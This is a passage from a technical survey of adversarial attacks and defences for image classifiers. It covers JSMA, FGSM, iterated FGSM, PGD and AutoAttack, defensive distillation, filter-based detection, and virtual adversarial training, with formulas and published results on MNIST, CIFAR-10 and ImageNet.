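The choice between logits and probabilities changes the map more than this explanation suggests. Probabilities add up to 1, so if changing a pixel raises the target's probability, it lowers the total for the other classes by the same amount. Therefore bᵢ = −aᵢ, the two conditions become one, and the score aᵢ|bᵢ| becomes aᵢ², the square of the target's derivative. The pair in the example above can only come from logits, because with probabilities a target derivative of 5 would always go with −5 for the other classes.

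Using probabilities also removes the reason to search for pairs. Any pixel that raises the target's probability meets both conditions, so the best pair is the two pixels with the largest derivatives. The second condition fails only when the first does, yet Wiyatno and Xu, who write their map with probabilities, defend the pair search on the ground that the other classes often violate the second condition.

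Nor do extreme derivatives by themselves spoil the ranking of pixels. Differentiating softmax gives

∂p_t / ∂xᵢ = p_t (∂z_t / ∂xᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ ∂zⱼ / ∂xᵢ)

The factor p_t can be tiny, below one in a million for the wrong classes of a confidently classified digit, but it is the same for every pixel, so it causes problems only when the numbers become so small that the computer rounds them to zero. This happens with defensive distillation, a training method that greatly enlarges the logits. Carlini and Wagner measured the logits' average total size at 482 in a distilled network and 5.8 in an ordinary one. On distilled MNIST networks, Wiyatno and Xu found that JSMA-F succeeded on 0.1% of images when increasing pixel values, while JSMA-Z succeeded on all of them.

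Using logits also has a drawback, because JSMA-Z gives every rival class the same weight. Carlini and Wagner describe a pixel that would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15. The attack rejects it, even though the least likely class would remain irrelevant. Worse, as Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020) point out in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, a pixel can pass both conditions and still lower the target's probability. Suppose three classes have probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, the second is the target, and brightening a pixel changes their logits at rates of 2, 1 and −10. Then a = 1 and b = −8, so the pixel passes with a score of 8. The score is high because the third class's logit drops sharply, but that class had almost no probability to lose. The bracket in the formula above equals 1 − (1.00 + 0.49 − 0.10) = −0.39, so the target's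 probability falls.

Test results differ on which version needs fewer pixels. The figures below show the average number of features changed when the attack increases pixel values, counting only the easiest target class for each image. Each of these attacks succeeded on every image.

| Data | Test | JSMA-F | JSMA-Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini and Wagner | 17 | 20 |
| MNIST | Wiyatno and Xu | 17.9 | 52.0 |
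| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and Wagner | 25 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wiyatno and Xu | 15.5 | 42.2 |

The two tests gave nearly the same result for JSMA-F on MNIST, but their results for JSMA-Z differ by a factor of 2.6. That gap may come from the code as much as from the networks. Still, only Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 result supports the original view that logits work better, and the advantage seems doubtful outside distilled networks.

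### The cost of comparing every pair

On an MNIST digit, the first step of the attack compares 784 × 783 / 2 = 306,936 pairs of pixels, and later steps compare slightly fewer. Scoring a pair takes only a few additions and a multiplication. Papernot and colleagues needed less than a second per image on a machine with a graphics processor, and spent most of that time building the saliency map. According to Combey and colleagues, the version in CleverHans turns a digit into all nine other classes in 2 seconds on a laptop.

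But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. A CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 colour values, has 4.7 million pairs. The ImageNet network that Carlini and Wagner attacked takes 299 × 299 colour images, which have 268,203 values and about 36 billion pairs at every step. They put the work at 2³⁶, or 69 billion, which roughly matches counting each pair in both orders. They could not run JSMA at this size and recorded it as failing on every ImageNet image. When they searched single pixels instead, the attack's success rate dropped sharply. *FastJSMA* (2025), one of several faster versions, still blames this quadratic growth for making the original impractical on large datasets.

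JSMA-F doesn't need to search every pair of pixels, because its best pair is always the two pixels with the largest derivatives, and a single pass through the list finds them. Carlini and Wagner reported that JSMA-F also failed on ImageNet, but the pair search can't be a fundamental obstacle for it.

### Results on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on a small LeNet-style convolutional network trained on MNIST. Starting from one example of each digit, with no limit on the number of pixels changed, they turned every digit into each of the nine others. They also started from a completely black image. When the target was 0, 2, 3 or 5, the pixels that the attack turned white formed a recognisable digit. Papernot and colleagues took this as a sign that the map finds pixels that matter for the class. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their stronger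 attacks, no digit was recognisable.

The main experiment used 10,000 images each from the training, validation and test sets, with nine targets per image, or 270,000 attempts in total. With the limit of 14.5% on changed pixels, 97.10% of attempts succeeded. The rate was almost the same for all three sets, so it made little difference whether the network had seen an image in training. A successful attack changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 of 784, which takes 16 steps.

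Such a change has a far smaller L0 size than an FGSM step at ε = 0.25, because it alters 32 pixels and the FGSM step alters up to 784. Its L-infinity size is up to four times as large, since a pixel that goes from black to white changes by 1. Its L2 size is √32 ≈ 5.7 if all 32 pixels go from black to white, which is similar to the FGSM step's maximum of 7.

Lowering pixels worked much less well. Of 9,000 attempts with θ = −1, 64.7% succeeded, with 3.62% of the pixels changed on average. The paper's explanation is that removing pixels removes information, which makes it harder for the network to extract what it needs to classify the image. A simpler reason may be that most of an MNIST image is already black, so far fewer pixels can be lowered. The printed algorithm includes these black pixels in its initial search set, and trying to lower one would waste part of a step. The gap also depends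 on the test. Wiyatno and Xu, who set no limit and counted only the easiest target for each image, succeeded on 100% of MNIST digits by lowering pixels with JSMA-F and on 99.1% with JSMA-Z.

The 97% figure also depends on the network. Combey and colleagues ran the CleverHans version of JSMA against a LeNet-5 network trained to 99.98% accuracy on the training set and 99.49% on the test set. With the same 14.5% limit, the attack succeeded in 87.34% of attempts on test images, and successful attacks changed about 45 pixels on average. They then trained a second network to about the accuracy of the one in the original experiment, and the success rate on 1,000 test images was 96.7%. The first result therefore doesn't contradict the original experiment, but modestly better training lowered the attack's success rate by about ten percentage points.

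### Easy and hard digits

About 2.9% of the 270,000 attempts failed, and the failure rate varied by digit. On the test images, Papernot and colleagues found that 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into another digit, while 1, 7 and 9 were easy. As targets, 1 and 7 were very hard to produce, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy. The pairs of original and target digits with low success rates also needed the most changed pixels when the attack succeeded.

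The researchers tracked the class probabilities during the attack and found that difficult combinations of original and target class needed more changes before the image left its original class, but about as many as the others to reach the target after that. They linked this to the network's greater confidence in some classes. The direction of the change probably matters as well. An attack that only adds white can easily close the loops of an 8, but it cannot erase the sides of a 0 to leave a 1. The MNIST network of Carlini and Wagner assigned an all-black image to class 1 and an all-white image to class 8, so adding white pixels moves an image away from class 1 and towards class 8.

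To compare combinations of digits, Papernot and colleagues defined the hardness of reaching target t from source class s as

H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ

where τ is the success rate and ε is the average share of changed pixels at that success rate. In practice they ran the attack with nine distortion limits between 0.3% and 38.3%, plotted the average distortion against the success rate, and estimated the area under the curve. If the success rate rises from 50% to 90% while the average distortion rises from 2% to 4%, that stretch adds 0.4 × 3% = 1.2% to the hardness.

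The measure is flawed because it would give a combination that never succeeds a hardness of zero, since there is no range of success rates to integrate over. Comparisons are fair only if the largest limit brings every combination close to full success. A limit of 38.3%, or 300 pixels, probably does.

Hardness requires thousands of completed attacks. For a defender who wants a warning in advance, Papernot and colleagues proposed the adversarial distance, which needs only the first saliency map:

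A(x, t) = 1 − (number of features with S(x, t) > 0) / (total number of features)

"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" defines adversarial distance as the share of features that score zero on the saliency map for target t. Its experiments count pairs of pixels instead of single pixels. A value near 1 means that the attack has few useful moves at the start, which predicts a difficult target. The paper averages the distance over 1,000 images and reports that its pattern across digits resembles that of the hardness values, but it bases this comparison on shaded charts and gives no correlation. It also suggests using the smallest adversarial distance over all images and targets to measure a whole network's robustness.

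The adversarial distance depends on how many pixels are useful to the attack, but ignores how strongly each one affects the output. An image with only 40 useful pixels, all of them very influential, would appear safe, although the average successful attack needs just 32. The distance is also affected by the equal weighting of the logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but if that amount varies with the image, it changes a and b, which can change how many pixels pass. Two networks that give identical probabilities for every image could therefore have different adversarial distances.

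### Retraining on the altered images

Papernot and colleagues added 18,000 adversarial images to the MNIST training set, trained a new network and attacked it 9,000 times. The success rate fell by 7.2%, to about 90%, and the average distortion rose by 37.5%, from 32 changed pixels to about 43. They called the analysis preliminary.

Combey and colleagues obtained a similar effect with 20,000 JSMA images. The attack's success rate on their network fell from 87.34% to 77.94%, and the average number of changed pixels rose from about 45 to 54. Test accuracy on clean images fell from 99.49% to roughly 99.3%.

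These gains are small compared with those from the first adversarial training with FGSM, but the two are hard to compare because a single signed step is easier to resist than a search of up to 56 steps. Both groups also generated their JSMA images only once, against the old network, so the new attacks could search for new weaknesses.

Another possible defence was to detect adversarial images by their isolated white pixels, which differ sharply from their neighbours. The sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher in the adversarial images than in the originals, but Papernot and colleagues saw no reason to expect this test to work reliably in other settings.

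### Is the forward derivative "much more powerful"?

According to Papernot and colleagues, forward-derivative approaches are "much more powerful" than the earlier techniques based on gradient descent. They argue that forward derivatives also suit networks trained without labels and give the attacker more control over which changes to make. Their experiments do not include FGSM or the L-BFGS attack, so the paper does not directly test the claim.

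It is true that the Jacobian contains more than a single loss gradient. JSMA throws most of this away, however, when it adds up the derivatives of all the classes except the target. In JSMA-F nothing extra survives. The loss for the target class is J(x, t) = −log p_t, which gives

∇p_t = −p_t ∇J(x, t)

The derivatives that JSMA-F ranks are therefore the entries of the targeted FGSM gradient, all multiplied by the same negative number. The attack raises the two pixels for which that gradient predicts the largest benefit, and one backward pass would be enough to choose them. JSMA-F differs from targeted FGSM in how it uses the gradient. It changes two pixels completely and then computes the gradient again.

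JSMA-Z uses different information, but this seems to make it less effective. Combey and colleagues multiplied each rival class's derivative by that class's probability, which brings the saliency map closer to the loss gradient. On the same MNIST network and test images, the success rate rose from 87.34% to 96.98%, and the average number of changed pixels fell from about 45 to 38.

JSMA was designed to change few features, but Carlini and Wagner built an L0 attack, using gradient descent, that changed far fewer. Its objective is the gap between the target's logit and the largest other logit. With target classes chosen at random, it changed 16 features on average on MNIST, against 45 for JSMA-F and 56 for JSMA-Z. On CIFAR-10 it changed 13, against 110 for JSMA-F and 58 for JSMA-Z. It took 2 to 10 times as long as their optimised version of JSMA.

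The argument about networks without labels is valid but limited. One can differentiate any output, but Papernot and colleagues left that case to future work, and gradient methods can also handle it, as the label-free perturbations of speaker recordings show. JSMA's novelty was to show that a targeted attack can succeed by changing very few pixels. It needs so few because of how it selects them, and a loss gradient can guide that selection just as well.

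### What a search without backtracking can miss

Papernot and colleagues describe JSMA as a best-first search without backtracking. At each step it picks the pair of pixels that looks best and does not revisit earlier choices. This keeps the attack simple, but it can go wrong in several ways.

A derivative predicts the effect of a very small change, while θ = +1 makes the largest change that the pixel allows. In the toy AND network, the output rises by 0.84 as the second input moves from 0.37 to 0.43, a slope of 14. At that slope, a change of 1 would raise the output by 14, but the output cannot exceed 1. On real networks, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compared such predictions with the true effect of changing one pixel completely, at points that an untargeted search had reached. The correlation between predicted and true effects was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine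 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, −0.09 on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet networks. The correlation may be higher for grey digits on a small network, but these results suggest that the size of a derivative is a poor guide to the effect of a full change.

JSMA keeps its pixel changes even when its prediction was wrong and they lower the target class's probability. It already runs the network after each step to see whether the image has reached the target class, so checking the probability too would add almost no computation. In the 2026 experiments, when the same search accepted every change instead of only those that helped, between 11.5 and 29.2 percentage points more CIFAR-10 images were still classified correctly.

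The saliency map also doesn't account for how much a pixel can still change. A pixel at 0.9 can increase by only 0.1, yet it gets the same score as a black pixel with the same derivatives, which can increase by 1.

The pair search can also overestimate the gain from two pixels whose effects overlap. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a target derivative of 3, but both work through one hidden unit that is fully active as soon as either turns white. The predicted gain is 6, but the actual gain is 3. A pair from different parts of the image, with derivatives of 3 and 2, might have given 5. Once the Jacobian is recomputed, the search will avoid that hidden unit, but the superfluous white pixel stays in the image and counts towards the limit.

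JSMA starts with no changed pixels and adds to them, while Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack starts by allowing every pixel to change and then excludes pixels one at a time. At each step it finds a successful perturbation, multiplies each pixel's change by its gradient to estimate how much that pixel contributes, and excludes the pixel that contributes least. It repeats this until it can no longer find a successful perturbation. Superfluous pixels tend to drop out because they contribute little. The final set may still not be the smallest possible, because this search is also greedy and never restores a pixel it has excluded.

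The attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* swaps pixels in and out during its search and keeps a swap only if it helps. With 20 pixels to change, it left 3% to 12% of images correctly classified on the nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. GreedyPixel, which ranks the pixels once using the gradient at the original image, left 48% to 69%. The comparison did not include JSMA, which would probably do better than GreedyPixel because it recomputes its derivatives after every step, but it also can't remove a pixel once it has chosen it.

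## How strong the attacks proved in tests from 2016 onward

The original JSMA experiments did not include FGSM, and Miyato and colleagues designed the virtual adversarial perturbation for training, so most of the evidence on how the three methods compare as attacks comes from later tests by other groups. Those tests differ in the networks, the targets and the permitted size of the perturbation, all of which can determine which attack looks strongest.

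### Three uses of one Jacobian

From here on, J stands for the logits' Jacobian instead of the loss. The Jacobian has one row per class and one column per pixel. Let p be the model's list of class probabilities, and let y be the correct label, written as a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

- FGSM changes the image by ε sign(Jᵀ(p − y)).
- The virtual adversarial perturbation lies along the leading eigenvector of Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J. Here diag(p) is a table with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ppᵀ is the table of all products pᵢpⱼ.
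- JSMA-Z, the logit version of JSMA, compares the entries of J themselves. For each pixel it takes the target class's entry and the sum of the other entries in the same column.

If three classes have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first is correct, p − y is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). FGSM therefore works against the correct class and in favour of each incorrect class in proportion to its current probability. The virtual method also weights classes by their probabilities, but its formula doesn't include y, so it doesn't distinguish a step towards an error from a step away from one. JSMA-Z doesn't use p, so it gives every incorrect class the same weight.

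The eigenvector is a combination of the rows of J, and a ten-class model has only ten of them. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) therefore writes the large matrix as QΛQᵀ, where the columns of Q are the gradients of the log-probabilities and Λ is diag(p), and works with a small matrix that has one row and one column per class. One such matrix is Λ^½QᵀQΛ^½, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the large one. If v is its leading eigenvector, QΛ^½v points along the direction the attacker needs. The calculation takes one gradient per class and needs no random start or power iteration on the large matrix, but it still leaves the sign of the direction undetermined.

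### Why the limit matters as much as the method

FGSM shifts a linear score w·x by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A step of L2 length ε can shift the score by at most ε times the L2 length of w. Changing k pixels by 1 each can shift it by at most the sum of the k largest absolute weights. The table gives the shifts for two models with 784 pixels.

| Weights | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | L2 step of length 2 | 32 pixels changed by 1 |
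|---|---|---|---|
| all 784 equal to 0.05 | 3.92 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 32 equal to 0.5, the rest zero | 1.6 | 5.66 | 16 |

FGSM is the strongest attack on the first model and the weakest on the second, where it is ten times weaker than the sparse attack. On the second model, all three attacks change the same 32 pixels in the same direction, and they differ in strength only because their limits allow different amounts of change per pixel. FGSM moves each pixel by 0.1, the L2 step by 0.35 and the sparse attack by 1. On the first model, FGSM and the L2 step again point in the same direction, while the sparse attack leaves 752 equally useful pixels unchanged.

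These figures favor the virtual method and JSMA because they assume that the L2 step has the right sign and that every chosen pixel can move by a full unit. Real networks presumably fall between the two models. A fair test should therefore compare attacks under the same kind of limit.

### Carlini and Wagner's comparison

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner built one attack for each of three measures of perturbation size and compared it with existing attacks designed for that measure. Their networks were 99.5% accurate on MNIST and 80% accurate on CIFAR-10, and for ImageNet they used the pretrained network Inception v3. They attacked 1,000 images from each dataset and reported separate results for the easiest target class, a random one and the hardest one.

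On MNIST and CIFAR-10, JSMA nearly always succeeded but changed far more pixels (the L0 measure) than necessary. For the hardest MNIST target, Carlini and Wagner's attack changed 33 pixels on average, JSMA-F (the probability version) changed 100, and JSMA-Z changed 180. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 24, 240 and 150, respectively. JSMA's only failures were with JSMA-Z, on 2% of the hardest MNIST targets.

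That success rate makes the attack look stronger than it is, because the test did not limit the number of changed pixels. The attack changed 180 pixels on average, well above the 112-pixel limit in the original JSMA experiments, which was close to the point where volunteers began to misread the digits.

JSMA could not run on ImageNet because it searches over pairs of pixels. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack succeeded on every ImageNet image. For a random target, it changed an average of 410 of an image's 89,401 pixels, or fewer than one in 200.

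For the L-infinity measure, the comparison included both FGSM and an iterated version of it. Iterated FGSM, also known as the basic iterative method, takes many steps of a small size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

x_{n+1} = clip(x_n + α sign(∇loss(x_n)))

The clip operation limits the change in each pixel to at most ε from its original value. Carlini and Wagner used the targeted versions of both attacks. The table shows the success rate before the comma and the average L-infinity size of the successful changes after it.

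| Data and target | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random | 42%, 0.26 | 100%, 0.19 | 100%, 0.16 |
| MNIST, hardest | 0% | 100%, 0.26 | 100%, 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 51%, 0.029 | 100%, 0.014 | 100%, 0.013 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest | 1%, 0.34 | 100%, 0.023 | 100%, 0.019 |
| ImageNet, random | 2%, 0.064 | 99%, 0.01 | 100%, 0.006 |
| ImageNet, hardest | 0% | 98%, 0.03 | 100%, 0.01 |

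Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest ε that worked on each image and recorded a failure only if they found none, so a badly chosen ε doesn't explain FGSM's failures. FGSM uses a single signed gradient, so it can move away from the image along only one path, and for most random targets that path never reached the target class. Recomputing the gradient along the way almost eliminated these failures.

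FGSM did much better when any wrong class counted as a success. For the easiest target it succeeded on 99% to 100% of images in all three datasets, and on ImageNet its average change was 0.004, as small as the strongest attack's. The ImageNet figure is the best of 100 target classes per image, each with its own search over ε, so it doesn't contradict the 63% to 69% error rates that Kurakin and colleagues measured with a single attempt at a fixed ε.

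Carlini and Wagner's claim that their attacks are never worse than earlier ones is almost true. For the easiest target on CIFAR-10, however, iterated FGSM needed a smaller average change (0.0078) than their own attack (0.0092).

### How defensive distillation hid the gradients

The same paper explains why defensive distillation, a well-known defence proposed by Papernot's group, had seemed so effective. The method first trains a network with a softened softmax, which divides the logits by a temperature T. It then uses that network's output probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same shape, also at temperature T. In use, the second network runs at the ordinary temperature of 1. On MNIST, the reported success rate of attacks fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

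A network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to produce logits about 100 times larger than usual. At temperature 1, the softmax then gives the correct class a probability of almost exactly 1, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds most of the other probabilities to zero. In the notation above, p equals y. FGSM's gradient Jᵀ(p − y) is then zero, and so are the probability derivatives that JSMA-F uses. The matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ is also zero, so the virtual method should fail too, although Carlini and Wagner didn't test it.

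Dividing a distilled network's logits by the distillation temperature T before the softmax restores the gradients. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) mentions a variant of JSMA that defeated defensive distillation this way. FGSM still failed after the division, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

Carlini and Wagner report that JSMA-Z failed too, although it never uses the softmax and so should avoid the rounding problem. They blame its equal treatment of all classes, which they say the larger logits make worse. This explanation seems incomplete, because multiplying every logit by 100 also multiplies both of a pixel's saliency values by 100, which doesn't change which pixels pass JSMA's conditions or how they rank. JSMA-Z also succeeded in Wiyatno and Xu's later test on distilled networks, so the failure may have been specific to Carlini and Wagner's networks or code.

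Carlini and Wagner's own attacks succeeded on every image against the distilled networks. They concluded that distillation adds almost no protection. On MNIST, the L0 attack had to change only 19 pixels instead of 16 for a random target. Distillation helped a little more on CIFAR-10, where the average L-infinity change rose from 0.013 to 0.023, which is still only about 2% of the brightness range.

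The case shows how easily a failed attack can be mistaken for evidence that a model is robust. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) also note, in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, that high benchmark accuracy under attack may only mean that the attack was poorly implemented. This was one of their reasons for publishing standard implementations of attacks.

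### FGSM and JSMA on the same networks

Xu and colleagues ran the CleverHans versions of FGSM, iterated FGSM and JSMA on 100 correctly classified images per dataset. The networks were 99.43% accurate on MNIST and 94.84% accurate on CIFAR-10. The two gradient-sign attacks were untargeted, while JSMA had to make the network predict a particular class. In the rows below, that class is the next one in numerical order.

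| Data | Attack | Success | Average confidence | L-infinity size | L2 size | Pixels changed | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 46% | 93.9% | 0.302 | 5.91 | 56% | 0.002 |
| MNIST | iterated FGSM | 91% | 99.6% | 0.302 | 4.76 | 51% | 0.01 |
| MNIST | JSMA | 71% | 74.5% | 1.000 | 4.33 | 4.7% | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 85% | 84.9% | 0.016 | 0.86 | 99.7% | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | iterated FGSM | 92% | 95.3% | 0.008 | 0.37 | 99.3% | 0.2 |
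| CIFAR-10 | JSMA | 100% | 43.3% | 0.896 | 4.95 | 7.9% | 8.4 |

JSMA beat FGSM on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though it had the harder task. When its target was the least likely class, JSMA succeeded on 48% of MNIST images and 98% of CIFAR-10 images. The MNIST rate is far below the 97% in the original experiments, probably because the network was better and the settings differed. On ImageNet, FGSM succeeded on 99% of images, while JSMA ran out of memory on the test machine, which had 64 GiB.

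JSMA changes few pixels, and its perturbations were smaller than FGSM's in L2 norm on MNIST but almost six times as large on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 gap arose because FGSM's tiny changes to every pixel were enough to fool that network.

JSMA's confidence is low because it stops as soon as the target becomes the most likely class, and with ten classes 43% can easily be enough for that. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack lets the user set the desired confidence. In the same test, it succeeded on every MNIST image with 99.99% confidence and changed 4.7% of the pixels, the same share as JSMA. However, it took 69 seconds per image, 86 times as long as JSMA. Carlini and Wagner had reported a factor of 2 to 10, so the running times seem to depend heavily on settings and code.

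### Which filter removes which attack

Xu and colleagues tested whether simple image filters could undo the attacks. One filter reduces the number of brightness levels. On MNIST it can round every pixel to black or white, which undoes a change of 0.3 to a pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8, but a pixel that JSMA has turned from black to white stays white. The other filter, median smoothing, replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, which erases isolated white dots but has little effect on faint changes spread over the whole image.

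The table shows how many images the networks classified correctly with and without the filters. The attacked images include those on which the attack failed.

| Data | Filter | FGSM images | JSMA images, next class | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 54% | 27% | 99.43% |
| MNIST | black and white | 92% | 50% | 99.33% |
| MNIST | median, 3 × 3 | 59% | 82% | 98.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 15% | 0% | 94.84% |
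| CIFAR-10 | 16 levels per colour | 21% | 23% | 93.11% |
| CIFAR-10 | median, 2 × 2 | 38% | 84% | 89.29% |

On MNIST, each filter works mainly against one kind of attack. On CIFAR-10, neither filter helps much against FGSM, and median smoothing lowers accuracy on unaltered images by more than five percentage points.

The filters are more useful for detection. Xu and colleagues ran the network on each image before and after filtering, and flagged the image if the two lists of probabilities differed by more than a threshold. They set the threshold to flag at most about 5% of clean images. A combination of filters caught every successful FGSM and JSMA image on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the method caught 84% to 89% of the JSMA images but only 21% of the FGSM images. Xu and colleagues were surprised that FGSM, one of the oldest attacks, was the hardest to detect, and suspected that its larger perturbations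 survive the filters better than those of newer attacks.

These results assume that the attacker doesn't know about the filters. The MNIST detector missed 68% of images made with an adapted version of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which also tries to keep the model's outputs on the filtered and unfiltered image close. Many of those images looked obviously wrong, and when Xu and colleagues limited the change to 0.3 per pixel, the attack's success rate dropped to 1%. They did not try an adapted JSMA.

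### Detection in batches

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, test images in batches rather than individually. Their detector measures how widely the network's internal features spread and how much they vary when random noise disturbs each image, and compares the batch with a reference set of clean images on both measures. A statistical test keeps the false alarm rate at about 5%.

The sparse attack in these experiments was Sparse-PGD, a recent method that limits how many pixels it changes. USAD detected the attack every time, whether it changed 10, 20, 50 or 100 pixels per CIFAR-10 image. Ten pixels are about 1% of such an image, far fewer than JSMA changed in Xu and colleagues' test. Zhou and colleagues did not test JSMA, but its images would probably be no harder to detect.

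FGSM was harder to detect when the changes were very small. In batches of 50 ImageNet images, USAD detected FGSM 97% of the time at ε = 4/255 but only 14% of the time at ε = 1/255. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 99% and 81%.

These batches consisted entirely of images that had fooled the classifier. When 80% of a CIFAR-10 batch was clean and the rest came from an iterated gradient attack at ε = 4/255, detection fell to 35%, so an attacker who sends one altered image among many ordinary ones is unlikely to be detected. Zhou and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the detector and tries to evade it. USAD still detected this attacker 82% of the time with ten images per batch, and almost always with 20. However, this attack changed every pixel slightly, and the tests against sparse attacks did not include an attacker who knows the detector.

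### Few tests of the virtual method as an attack

Attack libraries have long included the virtual adversarial method. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) lists it with FGSM, iterated FGSM and JSMA, but very few studies test it alongside them. The CleverHans report omits it from its list of attacks, although the library contains it. Miyato and colleagues measured how often CIFAR-10 networks misclassified virtual adversarial examples, but they were comparing two training methods rather than two attacks.

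Goyal and Chaudhari (2026) report a rare direct comparison in *Binary Iterative Method for Non-targeted Adversarial Attack*. They attacked Inception V3 on 1,000 ImageNet images, 95.8% of which it classified correctly before the attack. Accuracy fell to 62.8% under the virtual adversarial method, to 35.6% under FGSM and to 2.5% under iterated FGSM.

Goyal and Chaudhari don't give the size limits, so the virtual method may have done worse because it took a shorter step. The random sign could also explain the result. If half of the steps went the wrong way and left accuracy on those images at 95.8%, accuracy on the other half would have to be about 30% to produce the average of 62.8%. That is slightly lower than the 35.6% under FGSM. Networks with 1,000 classes may not behave this neatly, but the arithmetic fits the theory that the method finds a good line and then picks a direction along it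 by chance.

The experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports the same interpretation. When they used the correct label to choose the sign of the perturbation, their eigenvector attack did slightly better than the plain loss gradient. Neither study compares the method with a modern iterated attack at a stated, equal perturbation size.

### From a single step to PGD and AutoAttack

Iterated FGSM beat the single step in all three direct comparisons. In Xu and colleagues' MNIST test, at the same L-infinity size of 0.302, the iterated attack succeeded twice as often and produced a smaller L2 change. Single-step FGSM moves almost every pixel to the edge of its permitted range, whereas an iterated attack can stop anywhere inside that range and can correct a pixel that it first moved the wrong way. Iterating adds little time. The iterated attack took 0.01 seconds per MNIST image and 0.2 seconds per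 CIFAR-10 image.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Aleksander Madry's group introduced as a test and a training method, applies FGSM repeatedly from random starting points within the permitted range. The random start helps when a network's gradient at the original image is misleading, and restarting from several points gives the attacker more chances to find an error. A defence that works only against the first step, such as one that has learned the regular pattern FGSM produces, is unlikely to stop PGD.

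The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) compares networks trained in different ways at ε = 8/256, and shows how much the choice of test matters. The first row below is for training on PGD examples, and the other two are for single-step methods, which need less computation.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under 50-step PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.57% | 63.93% | 52.21% | 48.77% |
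| FGSM-EP | 79.28% | 65.04% | 53.54% | 45.66% |
| FGSM-RS | 72.95% | 52.64% | 40.40% | 37.67% |

Testing with FGSM overstates a model's accuracy under a stronger attack by 15 to 19 percentage points. It can also rank defences incorrectly. Training with FGSM-EP gives slightly higher accuracy than PGD training under FGSM, and even under PGD, but about three points lower under AutoAttack.

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks. Three use the model's gradients, and the fourth is a random search that needs only the model's outputs. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Zhou and colleagues describe AutoAttack as widely adopted for evaluating robustness. When a defence adds a filter or a detector, researchers also design an attack against it, as in the tests of feature squeezing and USAD. In the CleverHans report, Papernot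 and colleagues ask anyone who publishes such results to state the software version, the attacks and all their settings.

Results also depend on the permitted perturbation size, ε. Xu and colleagues tested an MNIST network trained on PGD examples with ε = 0.3. It resisted attacks of that size well, but its accuracy fell to 14.84% when they raised ε to 0.4.

Even AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robustness, since a better attack could lower the figure. On the PGD-trained network in the survey, Carlini and Wagner's attack left 48.01% of images correctly classified, slightly fewer than the 48.77% left by AutoAttack.

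## Training with virtual adversarial perturbations, 2015 to 2026

Virtual adversarial training (VAT), which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2015 and tested at length in 2017, uses the virtual adversarial perturbation to make a classifier more accurate on ordinary images, especially when few images are labelled. There is little evidence that VAT in its original form protects against attacks, but later defences use the same penalty with a stronger attack.

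### The training objective

VAT minimises the sum of two terms:

ℓ(θ) + α R(θ)

The first term, ℓ, is the cross-entropy loss on the labelled images. The second, R, is the KL divergence between the model's outputs at x and at x + r_vadv, averaged over all images, labelled and unlabelled. The number α sets the weight of this penalty.

VAT treats the perturbation and the output on the clean image as constants when it differentiates R with respect to the weights, so the update moves the output on the altered image towards the output on the clean one. With one power iteration, a training step needs three backward passes instead of one, so VAT takes up to three times as long as ordinary training.

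For small ε, the divergence at the worst-case change is about ½ε²λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian H. The whole penalty is then roughly

½ α ε² × (average of λ₁ over the images)

Only the product αε² matters in this range, so setting α = 1 and ε = 2 has the same effect as α = 4 and ε = 1. Miyato and colleagues therefore fixed α at 1 in their benchmark experiments and tuned only ε. At larger ε the approximation fails, and the two settings are no longer interchangeable.

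### How unlabelled images move the boundary

In the two-class logistic model, λ₁ equals p(1 − p)‖w‖². The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an image on the decision boundary and about 0.01 for one that the model classifies with 99% confidence, so the first adds about 25 times as much to the penalty as the second. Training can lower the penalty by moving the boundary to a region that contains few images, and this doesn't require labels. Miyato and colleagues illustrated this with 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in a plane. After ten updates the boundary still ran through the points. Further training moved it away from them and made the model more likely to give all the points in a cluster the same label.

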